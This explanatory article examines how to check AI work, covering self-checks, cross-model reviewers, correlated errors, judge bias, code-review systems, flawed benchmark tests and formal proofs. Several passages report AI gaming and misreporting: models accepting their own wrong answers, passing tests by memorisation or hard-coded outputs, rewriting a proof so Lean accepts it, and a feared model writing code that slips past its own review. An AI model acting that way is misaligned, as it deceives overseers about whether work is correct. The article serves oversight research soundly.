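4. A last copy receives the observation and both answers in random order, and picks the answer that the observation supports. The original acceptance stands only if it picks the original answer.

Suppose the worker enters $1,450 and another copy reads $1,540. A third copy would receive only the scan and a question about the second digit of the total. If it answers 5, an ordinary program can mark the entry as wrong. The third copy hasn't seen either answer, so it can't simply agree with one, and reading a single digit is a much smaller task than reading the whole bill.

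MirageCheck reduced the average miss rate from 71% to about 45% in one of the paper's tables and to about 40% in another. Extra model calls alone did not explain the improvement. When Jin and colleagues took the majority verdict of nine ordinary checks, which uses about as much compute as MirageCheck, the miss rate on two of the datasets was 76%, compared with 56% for MirageCheck.

The repair also increases false alarms. On one dataset, it cut the miss rate from 72% to 40% but raised the false alarm rate from 15% to 31%. At the invoice firm's prices, a check with those rates and nine times the running cost would be worth about $230 a week, slightly less than the ordinary check's $250. The firm would do better to use it only for large payments, where catching an error is worth far more than the $5 it costs to resolve a rejection.

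Jin and colleagues also let the models revise their answers over five rounds, using the verdicts as feedback. With ordinary checks, accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck, it ended at 41.3%, so the better check prevented this drop but did not make the answers more accurate.

### A weak outsider can be worse than a strong copy

Replacing a fresh copy with a different model also changes the checker's ability. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can matter. Three leading models of 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote proofs for mathematics competition problems. Human experts spent more than 500 hours grading 1,860 steps from these proofs and found 780 of them wrong. Then 29 checkers judged the same steps.

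The main score averages the share of right steps a checker accepts and the share of wrong steps it rejects, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-5 scored 86.5%, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.6% and the open model Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.3%. The weaker checkers mostly failed by accepting nearly everything. The published scores imply that Llama accepted about 90% of the wrong steps and Claude Sonnet 4 about 56%.

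Claude Sonnet 4 caught few of the errors in the stronger models' proofs. A fresh copy of GPT-5 would therefore have been a better checker of GPT-5's proofs than Claude Sonnet 4, even though the latter came from a different developer. All three models now have successors, but a firm faces the same choice whenever it considers using a cheap model to check an expensive one.

A high miss rate on a model's own work isn't enough to establish self-preference. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own proofs than in the other models' proofs. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's proofs, so Gemini's errors may have been harder to find. Claude Sonnet 4's errors were the easiest for all the checkers to catch.

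Pandit and colleagues are optimistic that a checker may not need to be as strong as the worker, because each of the three models was right more often when judging its own steps than when writing them. But a checker that accepted every step would be right as often as the worker, so this result shows only that the models rejected more wrong steps than correct ones.

The same experiments suggest a cheap way to improve a checker, which is to let it reason for longer. When OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B reasoned for longer about each proof, its score rose from 61 to 75 on a version of the measure that penalises lopsided checkers. Taking a majority vote of up to 16 quick checks by the smaller gpt-oss-20B barely helped. A firm with money for more computation should probably spend it on one longer check instead of many quick ones.

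### Using a fresh copy and a different model together

A firm can also use both kinds of checker on the same work. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Song had the same model plant five errors in each, 150 in all. The reviewers were fresh copies of Claude, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. A program matched their reports to the planted errors.

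One review by a fresh copy and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the errors (56.7%). Two reviews by fresh copies found 64 (42.7%). The first fresh copy had found 56, so a second copy added eight and GPT-5.4 added 29. GPT-5.4 still missed many of the errors that Claude missed. If their misses had been independent, they would have both missed about 54 of the same errors, but they missed 65.

The gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability more than from its difference from Claude. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors on its own, more than any of the fresh copies. On the 29 items where both comparisons were possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that chance could explain. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model that also differs from Claude, found 20–24% of the errors per review, compared with 27% for a fresh copy of Claude.

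The results also call for caution because the study has one author and has not been peer reviewed. The three fresh-copy runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline comparison used the best one. Across all possible pairings, mixed pairs found 45–57% of the errors and pairs of fresh copies found 30–43%. No raw output survives for any of the reviews by Claude, so nobody can verify those records. Song excluded one run after finding most of its reported errors, word for word, in the script that had written the results file. The matching program could credit a reviewer just for naming the right line, and no person audited its matches. The experiment gives a firm good reason to try a mixed pair on its own work, but the percentages are a poor basis for setting a budget.

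In Song's experiment, reviews in a new conversation found almost the same share of errors as reviews in the original one (27% and 28%). But the experiment may have hidden the main benefit of moving to a new conversation, because the errors were planted in separate sessions and the model had no earlier argument in favour of them. This could explain the apparent conflict with the evidence on self-attribution bias.

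The better reviewer also seemed to depend on the material. On code, fresh copies scored highest on a measure that combines errors found with the accuracy of the reports. On tutorials, every outside model beat every version of Claude. Song did not test these differences statistically, but they are a reason to compare checkers separately for each kind of work.

A different model can also lack knowledge that the worker has. A keyword search classed 136 of the outside models' 1,995 false alarms as claims that a Claude-specific feature or tool did not exist. An invoice checker might similarly reject a correct entry because the checker's training data predates a tax rate change.

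### Different models also make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures overlap much more broadly. It reports how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different developers and had different designs.

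These percentages are not miss rates, because they leave out the questions that only one model got wrong. Suppose two models enter the same 1,000 invoices and both get the same 40 wrong. If they make the same mistake on 60% of those, comparing their entries will miss 24 errors and expose the other 16. The percentage for invoices could be quite different, because an amount can be wrong in far more ways than a multiple-choice answer. Two random misreadings will seldom match, but two models that both wrongly enter the total with tax will match every time.

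A firm that buys models from two different companies may also not get independent checks. When a Google model and a model from the company Writer both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. The researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

Overlap of this kind also makes judges more lenient towards some models than others. Earlier studies had found that model judges favour their own output, and a common remedy is to use a different model as the judge. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether this is enough. They started from a standard measure of how far two models succeed and fail on the same items:

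similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here two models agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each right on 90% of invoices will agree on 82% by chance, because both are right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they share half their errors, they agree on 90%. That is 8 percentage points above chance out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.44. Independent models score zero. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its top choice.

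Nine language models judged the answers of 39 models without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even when each model's accuracy was controlled for. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as right, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model did better, getting 51% right while Qwen2.5-7B got 41%. The strongest judges were also biased, although similarity influenced the smaller judges more.

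Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. This makes it harder to find a good outside checker for a strong worker, because the models capable enough to check its work are also the most likely to share its errors.

Different models still have something to offer each other, even at the same size. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had a second model read the first model's answer without writing a verdict. They measured how improbable the second model found each fragment of the answer, using its perplexity:

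perplexity = exp(−average of log *p*)

where *p* is the probability that the second model gives to each fragment. For example, if the first model answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, a second model that gives a high probability to 1941 will give a low one to 1942, so the perplexity will be high.

On a broad multiple-choice test, this measure separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.73, against 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The second model did not need to be stronger. One model with 7 billion weights flagged another's errors with an AUROC of 0.90, while the other model's own uncertainty did no better than chance. On some questions that came with a source text, though, the first model's own uncertainty worked better.

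Gorbett and Jana tested only models with up to 8 billion weights. Their method also needs the second model's probabilities for text it did not write, which a firm can get by running an open model itself. The method costs much less than having the second model write a review, so the firm could use it on every invoice to decide which ones need a fuller check.

### Choosing the checker

A fresh copy is the sensible default because it costs little more than a recheck in the same conversation and doesn't require the firm to send its invoices to a second vendor. The new conversation should include any facts the copy needs, such as a note that the supplier bills in dollars, but not the worker's reasoning.

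The firm should switch to a different model only if that model checks the worker's own entries better overall, counting both the errors it catches and the false alarms it raises. Good candidates do the task about as well as the worker. A much weaker model is unlikely to be a better checker, however different it is. Planted errors, or errors from another model, are a poor substitute for the worker's own because they can hide the leniency that Jin and colleagues measured.

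A second check should be judged differently, by how many of the first checker's misses it catches. In Song's headline runs, the second fresh copy caught 8 (9%) of the 94 errors the first had missed, while GPT-5.4 caught 29 (31%). Suppose the invoice firm's first check leaves 70 wrong entries and a second check would reject another 5% of the right ones. At Song's rates, a second fresh copy would catch six errors and lose the firm about $50 a week, while the different model would catch 22 and be worth about $510 a week. If the first check left only 20 errors, the different model would catch six and also lose the firm about $50 a week.

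No choice of model will help with an error that the bill itself cannot expose, such as a fraudster's bank account number.

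## Giving the checker tests, tools and sources

A checker that can look up a record, do a calculation or run a test can find errors that aren't visible from the bill alone. This outside evidence also makes a copy of the worker more useful as a checker, because the evidence isn't affected by the mistakes both copies tend to make.

### When checking is easier than doing

Many proposals to have models check models assume that checking an answer is easier than producing it. Solving a Sudoku puzzle can take a long search, but a program can check a finished grid just by confirming that the printed digits are unchanged and that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 once. A program can also check every step of a formal proof by rule, however hard the proof was to find, because the proof is written in an exact language. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by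 Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, gives a precise version of this assumption for software, where finding true statements about what a program does is harder than checking statements that someone else supplies.

NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems are much harder to solve than to check, although nobody has proved it. Even if they're right, that doesn't show that checking is easier in general, because NP includes only problems that have a quick check.

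A strategy memo has no such check. To check a memo on whether a company should open a factory in Brazil, a reviewer has to think about the market, the competitors and the options the memo left out, which is most of the work of writing it. A doctor checking a report that a scan shows no tumour has to look at the whole scan again. This may partly explain why the models Jin and colleagues tested accepted 71% of their own wrong answers about medical images. Even mathematics is hard to check when the proof is in ordinary prose. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents a model's attempts at ten research problems, says that correctness is "hard to establish without expert review".

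The difficulty of checking an answer also depends on the question and on who answered it. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 14 open models and GPT-4o as checkers on 12 benchmarks. The checkers recognised right answers more reliably when the problems were easy, and detected errors more easily when weak models had made them. But a firm most needs help with hard cases and with the few errors that a good worker still makes, and the checkers did worse on both.

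Checking is sometimes harder than doing. Suppose a contractor delivers a program and claims that it has no security holes. The contractor could have used only simple, safe methods, but the checker has to rule out every input an attacker might try, because the attacker will look for one the checker missed.

A wrong answer can also be hard to disprove without new information. Suppose the invoice model wrongly charges a bill for "consulting services" to the marketing department. Nothing on the bill contradicts this, so more reasoning wouldn't help a checker find the error. A short phone call to the person who ordered the work would settle the question.

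One reply is that a checker can reject a doubtful answer and ask for one that is easier to check. For example, the firm could refuse any bill without a purchase order number, so the checker could look up the number instead of making a judgment about the consultants. The firm therefore has some control over how hard checking is, though some suppliers would be paid late and somebody would have to chase them for the number.

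### Turning an invoice into claims that could fail

To use outside evidence, the firm breaks the worker's output into claims that evidence could contradict, such as "The supplier delivered 20 cartons" rather than "The entry looks reasonable." It then gets evidence on each claim from somewhere other than the worker, and accepts the output only if the evidence supports every claim.

Suppose a supplier bills the firm for 20 cartons of paper at $70 each. That comes to $1,400, or $1,540 with 10% tax. The model enters $1,540 as the pre-tax total and charges it to office supplies.

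| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The total without tax is $1,540 | A program multiplies 20 by $70 and gets $1,400 | False |
| The firm ordered 20 cartons at $70 | The purchase order shows the same quantity and price | True |
| The supplier delivered 20 cartons | The delivery note shows 18 | False |
| The firm has not entered this bill before | A search for the supplier and bill number finds nothing | True |
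| The bank account belongs to the supplier | The number matches the supplier's file | True |
| The cost belongs to office supplies | The purchase order doesn't give a cost centre | Unknown |

The wrong total is the model's mistake, which the firm can correct, but the missing cartons are the supplier's. The model copied the quantity from the bill correctly, so rereading the bill would not reveal that the firm owes $1,386, including tax, for 18 cartons, and not $1,540. Accountants call this comparison of a bill with its purchase order and delivery note a three-way match, and firms used it long before language models.

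The firm also needs a rule for claims it cannot settle. It shouldn't treat "unknown" as "true", or the check will pass every invoice whose records are missing. A person could look up the cost centre, but a wrong one costs only $5 on average, so the firm might accept the entry and record that nobody verified it. In *The Verification Stack*, Wang and Smith (2026) describe a software-testing agent from their company, OpenHands, that follows a similar rule. The agent starts the changed program and uses it as a customer would, by opening web pages or sending requests, then posts its commands, the program's output and screenshots. If several quite different attempts fail, it reports what it could not verify.

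Most of the invoice check doesn't need a language model. A model is useful for reading scans and finding the right records, but ordinary programs can do the sums and comparisons. The firm should write the main list of claims itself, because a worker that misunderstands the task will probably write claims based on the same misunderstanding. When a record contradicts an entry, a person rather than the model should decide whether the record is wrong.

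This kind of check can be worth a lot even if it catches few errors. In the firm's weekly log, the 25 tax mistakes and five double entries make up 30 of the 100 errors but $3,000 of the $4,000 total cost. Suppose two programs, one that adds up the lines and one that searches for duplicates, catch all 30 and raise false alarms on 45 correct entries. Their overall miss rate is 70% and their false alarm rate is 5%, the same as the weak check's in the earlier comparison. But after subtracting the cost of resolving rejections and running the check, they are worth $2,575 a week, compared with $775 for the weak check.

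Outside evidence is only as reliable as the process that produced it. If the warehouse clerk copied "20 cartons" from the purchase order without counting them, the delivery note would match the order even if fewer cartons had arrived. The nurse who agrees with a dose she has just heard has the same problem. If the model read both the lines and the total from a blurry scan, adding up the lines shows only that its readings are consistent. If a fraudster persuaded an employee last month to change the bank details in the supplier's file, checking against that file won't expose the fraud.

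### Code reviewers that can run the code

Software companies have taken this approach furthest, because a checker can run a program and see what happens. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which someone else reviews before the change becomes part of the shared code. OpenAI and Anthropic now have models do part of this review. Both have published results, but the figures are their own and concern products they sell.

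*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex programming models. Most earlier attempts at automatic review gave the model only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. That is fast, but it hides how the change affects the rest of the program. OpenAI's reviewer can search the whole repository (all the project's files) and run code to check whether suspected problems are real.

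With only the changed lines, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. When the researchers also gave it the repository and let it run code, it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review improved it further. These results support giving a checker tools, but the researchers added both tools at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from running code and how much from reading more code.

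The reviewer and the model that writes the code are the same underlying model with different tasks. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code. On pull requests written by people, 53% of its comments led to a change. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains "similarly effective" on the model's own code, but acknowledge that the two sets of pull requests may differ in other ways.

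The figures show that a model can find problems in its own work that people consider worth fixing. But they don't give a miss rate, because nobody knows how many errors remained in the 64% of model-written pull requests that received no comment. A change to the code also doesn't always mean the comment was right, because an author may accept a harmless suggestion just to finish the review, and authors often use Codex to make the change. The lower figure for model-written code could mean that the reviewer raises more false alarms there, or that people are less willing to work on code they didn't write.

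Trębacz and colleagues also argue that checking code can take less computation than writing it. A model often has to explore many possibilities to write a correct change, but it usually needs only a few well-chosen suspicions and tests to find a fault in a change. They tested this on problems that an earlier review model had raised and people had confirmed. The new reviewer found a large share of the serious problems even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. More computation mostly reduced false alarms. However, the reviewer consistently found a larger share of the known problems in code written by people than in code written by the model, and reducing its computation hurt its performance more on the model's code.

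This may mean the reviewer has more trouble with its own kind of error, but the experiment couldn't show how much more. Its test set contained only problems that an earlier OpenAI reviewer had found, so it left out any error that both generations of the model overlook.

Trębacz also worries, in a 2025 talk with the same title as the post, that a model that both writes and reviews code might write code that gets past its own review. OpenAI watches for this by comparing how often the reviewer usefully flags problems in model-written and human-written code. That comparison could detect a general decline, but probably not a rare, well-hidden flaw.

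### Deciding which warnings are worth raising

OpenAI could make its reviewer report every possible problem or only the ones it is most sure of. Trębacz and colleagues propose choosing comments with the highest expected value:

value of a comment = P(right) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

P(right) and P(wrong) are the chances that the comment is right and that it is wrong. This formula gives the value of a single warning, while the invoice firm's earlier formula gave the value of a whole check.

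Suppose it costs $5 to look into each warning about an invoice, and a false alarm does no further harm. A warning about a $300 double payment is worth raising if it has more than a 1.7% chance of being right. For an average error of $40, the chance has to be above 12.5%. A warning about a $5 cost-centre mistake is never worth raising, because even a correct one saves only the $5 spent checking it. Trębacz and colleagues similarly point out that a reviewer can correctly flag a misspelled comment in someone's private research notebook and still waste the owner's time.

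False alarms do further harm because developers stop using a tool that is slow or noisy. OpenAI therefore accepted a higher miss rate in return for fewer false alarms. Developers can still adjust the balance for a particular project, from reporting only the most serious problems to reporting as many as possible.

OpenAI makes the opposite choice for the automatic checks it uses when training models to write code. It wants those checks to catch as many mistakes as possible and can tolerate more false alarms, because no developer has to read them. The invoice firm could likewise use a sensitive check where a false alarm only makes a program look up one more record, and a check with fewer false alarms where each one interrupts a person.

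Judging whether a warning is right can also be hard. Trębacz says in her talk that even experienced engineers struggled to assess comments on code they didn't maintain. More than once, she thought a comment on her own code was wrong, then found after an hour of work that it was right. A comment with a failing test would be much quicker to judge than one that only describes a suspected problem.

### Anthropic's reviewer

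Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) announced a more expensive system, in which a team of agents reviews each pull request. The agents look for bugs in parallel, try to verify them to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. A person still decides whether to approve the changes.

Before Anthropic introduced the system, 16% of the company's pull requests received substantive comments. Afterwards, 54% did. The system found problems in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, with an average of 7.5, and in 31% of those with fewer than 50, with an average of 0.5. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. In one case, the system stopped a one-line change that looked routine but would have prevented users from logging in to a service.

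The rise from 16% to 54% shows that Anthropic's code gets more comments, which may not mean proportionally fewer bugs. The figure for incorrect findings is impressive, but it depends on engineers marking the bad ones. If they ignored some without marking them, the system would look more accurate than it is. None of these figures measures the share of bugs the system misses. To estimate that, a company needs to run the system on changes with known faults, for example by replaying past incidents, as Anthropic has also done.

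At $15 each, reviewing 1,000 invoices this way would cost the firm $15,000 a week and prevent only $4,000 worth of errors. The firm could justify such a review for a $200,000 payment with confusing contract terms, or for a change to the program that pays everyone.

### When the tests are wrong

A test can reject correct work, accept incorrect work, or reward a worker for something other than doing the job. The best-documented example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies used for about a year and a half to compare their models. Each problem came from a real fault in one of 12 open-source projects. A model received the project's code and a description of the fault, and wrote a fix. It passed if the fix made the failing tests succeed without breaking tests that already passed.

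OpenAI had created this set in 2024 because the tests in an earlier version were unreliable. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed sound. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later review of the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them, or about 82.

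In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one problem was to write a tool that reads the type information in Python programs. The tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, but that name wasn't in the description, so correct solutions that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that nobody had asked for. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

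OpenAI audited only problems that models often failed, so the 59% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole set. The 82 flawed problems are about 16% of the 500. That was enough to matter, because the best models' scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and many of the remaining "errors" were caused by faulty tests.

OpenAI chose problems that models had failed, so it was also unlikely to find tests that accept wrong solutions. Tests did accept wrong solutions in other experiments. All 11 backdoors in Winninger's experiment passed the automatic tests, and Knight and Leveson's programs contained faults that 200 acceptance tests had not revealed.

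A model can also pass a test without having the skill it is meant to measure. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes. All the leading models OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems, so they had evidently seen those problems in training. OpenAI therefore stopped reporting scores on the set and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro. According to NeuronFeed, a later OpenAI audit also found serious faults in about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems.

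Besides remembering answers, which isn't necessarily an attempt to cheat, a model can learn to pass a check without doing the task. If it can see the tests, it can write a program that returns the expected answers for those inputs and fails on all others. The invoice firm has a similar weakness if it accepts any entry with a valid purchase order number. A model that can't find the right order might attach another open order from the same supplier for the same amount. The firm can make this harder by also matching each item and quantity, and by closing each order line once it has paid for it. It should also prevent the worker from editing the records used to check its work.

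When a test and a worker disagree, the test may be wrong. The firm should have a person investigate a sample of the disagreements and record which side was wrong. If a test keeps rejecting good work, the firm should correct it before telling a model to keep trying until its work passes.

### What a proof checker confirms

Formal proof is the strictest kind of outside evidence. A model can safely write both an argument and its formal version in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, because the checking program's result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how confident they were in it.

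OpenAI's release of mathematical results in October 2026 shows how much tools can help with checking and what they leave unresolved. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

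It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because one contained an argument with a wrong sign, and the other two relied on that argument. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* adds that the company revised another 14 to fix proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. A proof checker easily catches a wrong sign if someone has translated the faulty step faithfully. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told reporters that he expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but was concerned about the ones without Lean proofs.

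For those, readers have to rely on judgment, which can be difficult. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the most prominent results, and it called the result "a serious hallucination". That is one model's assessment of another's work, and a reader who can't follow the proof can't tell which model is right.

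One reason not to require a Lean proof for everything is the amount of work it can take. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives the example of an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalise. The written proof could cite a deep theorem that mathematicians had already established, but nobody had put that theorem into Lean, so the formal version had to include a full proof of it.

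Even when a Lean proof exists, it confirms only the statement written in Lean. It doesn't confirm that this statement is the one the author meant, or that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show the difference with a simple theorem:

if *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1, then *p*(*x*) ≥ 0 for every *x* ≥ −1

The theorem is true, because *p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and neither factor is negative in that range. The researchers wrote a false proof that used (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead. At *x* = 0, this gives −1, while *p*(0) is 1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to translate the false proof into Lean. The model found the right factors and returned a correct proof, which Lean accepted. This did not confirm the written proof, because Lean had checked a different one.

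Bastounis and colleagues explain why this happens. A model that has to produce code that Lean accepts will keep revising until it succeeds. The procedure doesn't reward it for keeping the original argument, and if that argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by replacing it.

They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The company announced the proof in September 2026 as a solution to one of mathematics' best-known open problems and published a Lean version with it. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five, so the Lean result is weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean code give different bounds and argue for them differently. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code can't show that the written proof is right, not that the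 proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

The paper also proves that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, so faithful translation can't be fully automated. That result covers all possible texts, and a mathematician can still check whether one Lean statement matches one theorem. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) lists what such a check of the Navier–Stokes proof would involve. Someone outside the company has to compile the code on a clean system, examine the imported files and the axioms it assumes, and confirm that the formal statements match the official prize problem. The axioms need checking because Lean will accept a proof that assumes its difficult step as an axiom.

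This is still much less work than checking the whole proof by hand, since a reader only has to understand the final statement, its definitions and its assumptions. But a proof checker can't decide what the statement should be, so a person has to. The invoice firm's three-way match has the same limit, since the bill, purchase order and delivery note will all agree even if an employee orders a television for their own home through the firm.

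## Deciding what people review and keeping their review effective

Most of the checks described so far leave some entries for a person. At the invoice firm, the strong check rejects 125 entries a week, and somebody has to resolve them. The firm could also have a person read the entries the check accepts, read everything without an automatic check, or read only the payments where an error would do the most harm. These choices differ in how much reading they take and how often the reader comes across an error.

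| What a person reads | Entries a week | Wrong entries among them | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, with no automatic check | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| What the strong check rejects | 125 | 80 | 64% |
| Everything the strong check accepts | 875 | 20 | 2.3% |
| A random sample of what it accepts | 130 | about 3 | 2.3% |

Having a person approve every entry is a poor choice for this firm. Reading all 1,000 entries at $5 each costs $5,000 a week, more than the $4,000 the errors cost. Resolving only the rejected entries costs $625 and removes errors that would have cost $3,200.

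Reading a sample of the accepted entries is a different sort of purchase. The chance that a sample of *n* entries contains at least one of the 20 wrong ones is

chance = 1 − (855 ÷ 875)ⁿ

if we treat the draws as independent. With 130 entries, the chance is 95%. But the sample contains only about three errors on average, so the firm pays $650 to find $120 worth of mistakes. It would do this to learn whether the check still works, and it could spread the 130 entries over a month to save money. The formula also assumes that the reader recognises every wrong entry. A reader who misses 40% of them has only an 83% chance of finding one, and would need a sample of about 217 to get back to 95%.

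The remaining option is to choose entries for review by how much harm an error could do. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a way to do this for agents, sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether they can be undone. One set of rules blocks dangerous actions, another allows low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. The invoice firm might forbid the model to change bank details, let it post small bills from known suppliers, and send a person every payment above $20,000 and every first payment to a new account. The firm can correct a wrong cost centre at any time, but it may never recover money sent to a fraudster.

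A rule that sends costly payments to a person doesn't depend on the checker's verdict, so a fraudulent $80,000 bill still reaches a person if the check wrongly accepts it. Suppose the rule covers 20 accepted payments a week, and reading them costs $100. That is worth paying if it prevents even one large loss in several years. The firm's best plan is probably to resolve every rejected entry, read the costly payments whatever the check concluded, and sample the rest. How well this works depends on whether people notice the errors in what they read.

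### Why reviewers miss errors

People are much worse at finding things that rarely appear. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for a tool among overlapping, half-transparent photographs and missed a much larger share of the tools when few pictures contained one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate in an artificial baggage-screening task. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players looking for 78 kinds of illegal item found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

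Training doesn't remove the problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

These experiments used pictures, and checking an invoice against a purchase order is more structured, so the effect may not carry over. If it does, it should matter most for the entries that the automatic check has accepted, because only 2.3% of those are wrong. If the worker improved until it made 10 errors in 1,000 entries, the same check would leave two errors among roughly 940 accepted entries, or 0.2%. Better models would therefore make the human reviewer's job harder, even though they would leave less harm for the reviewer to prevent. It is much easier to stay alert when reviewing the rejected entries, because nearly two thirds of them are wrong.

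Researchers have several explanations for the misses. One is that people stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* adds that, in some circumstances, people get into the habit of answering "nothing there" and press the button too quickly. Reviewers might catch that sort of slip if the software let them take back their last answer. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) blame wandering attention in their study of 60 people, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

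A company that wants models to write its documents and managers to check them should therefore ask how many words of ordinary business English a manager can check in a day, for accuracy and sense, before their attention lapses. Checking is tiring because the manager has to stay alert for mistakes that rarely occur, though it can seem easy because saying yes or no takes less time than writing. The daily limit surely varies from person to person, and people have an incentive to exaggerate their own. A manager who exceeds it may not find out for months, because a page with an unnoticed error looks the same as a correct one.

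The other cause is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept an answer a machine has already given and look for less information of their own. It can occur even when errors are common.

### Confident reviewers of an agent's code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and a coding agent to do them. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a fault that made the visible tests fail. In the remaining two, it had a fault that the visible tests did not catch, so participants could find it only by reading the code, thinking about the requirements or running their own tests.

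The reviewers fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults for which the researchers had results, a miss rate of 61%. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. So a reviewer's confidence, like a model's, is weak evidence that the work is right.

A third of the tasks had a hidden fault and another third had a visible one, so rarity can't explain these results. Laziness doesn't explain them well either, because participants did some checking beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases. Often, they chose checks that couldn't reveal the fault. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the task's example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

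In 23 cases, participants made only general checks of the first sort, or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In 35, they produced evidence that revealed the fault, but in five of those they did not understand it, and in four more they saw the fault and failed to repair it. They fixed the remaining two faults by other means. This suggests that the invoice firm should tell reviewers which mistakes to look for. A reviewer who knows that the model confuses totals with and without tax can test for that directly.

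After seeing how their first three solutions fared, participants fixed 51% of the hidden faults in the second half of the session, up from 28% in the first. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. Their confidence hardly changed. Practice may account for some of the improvement, since there was no comparison group that went without feedback.

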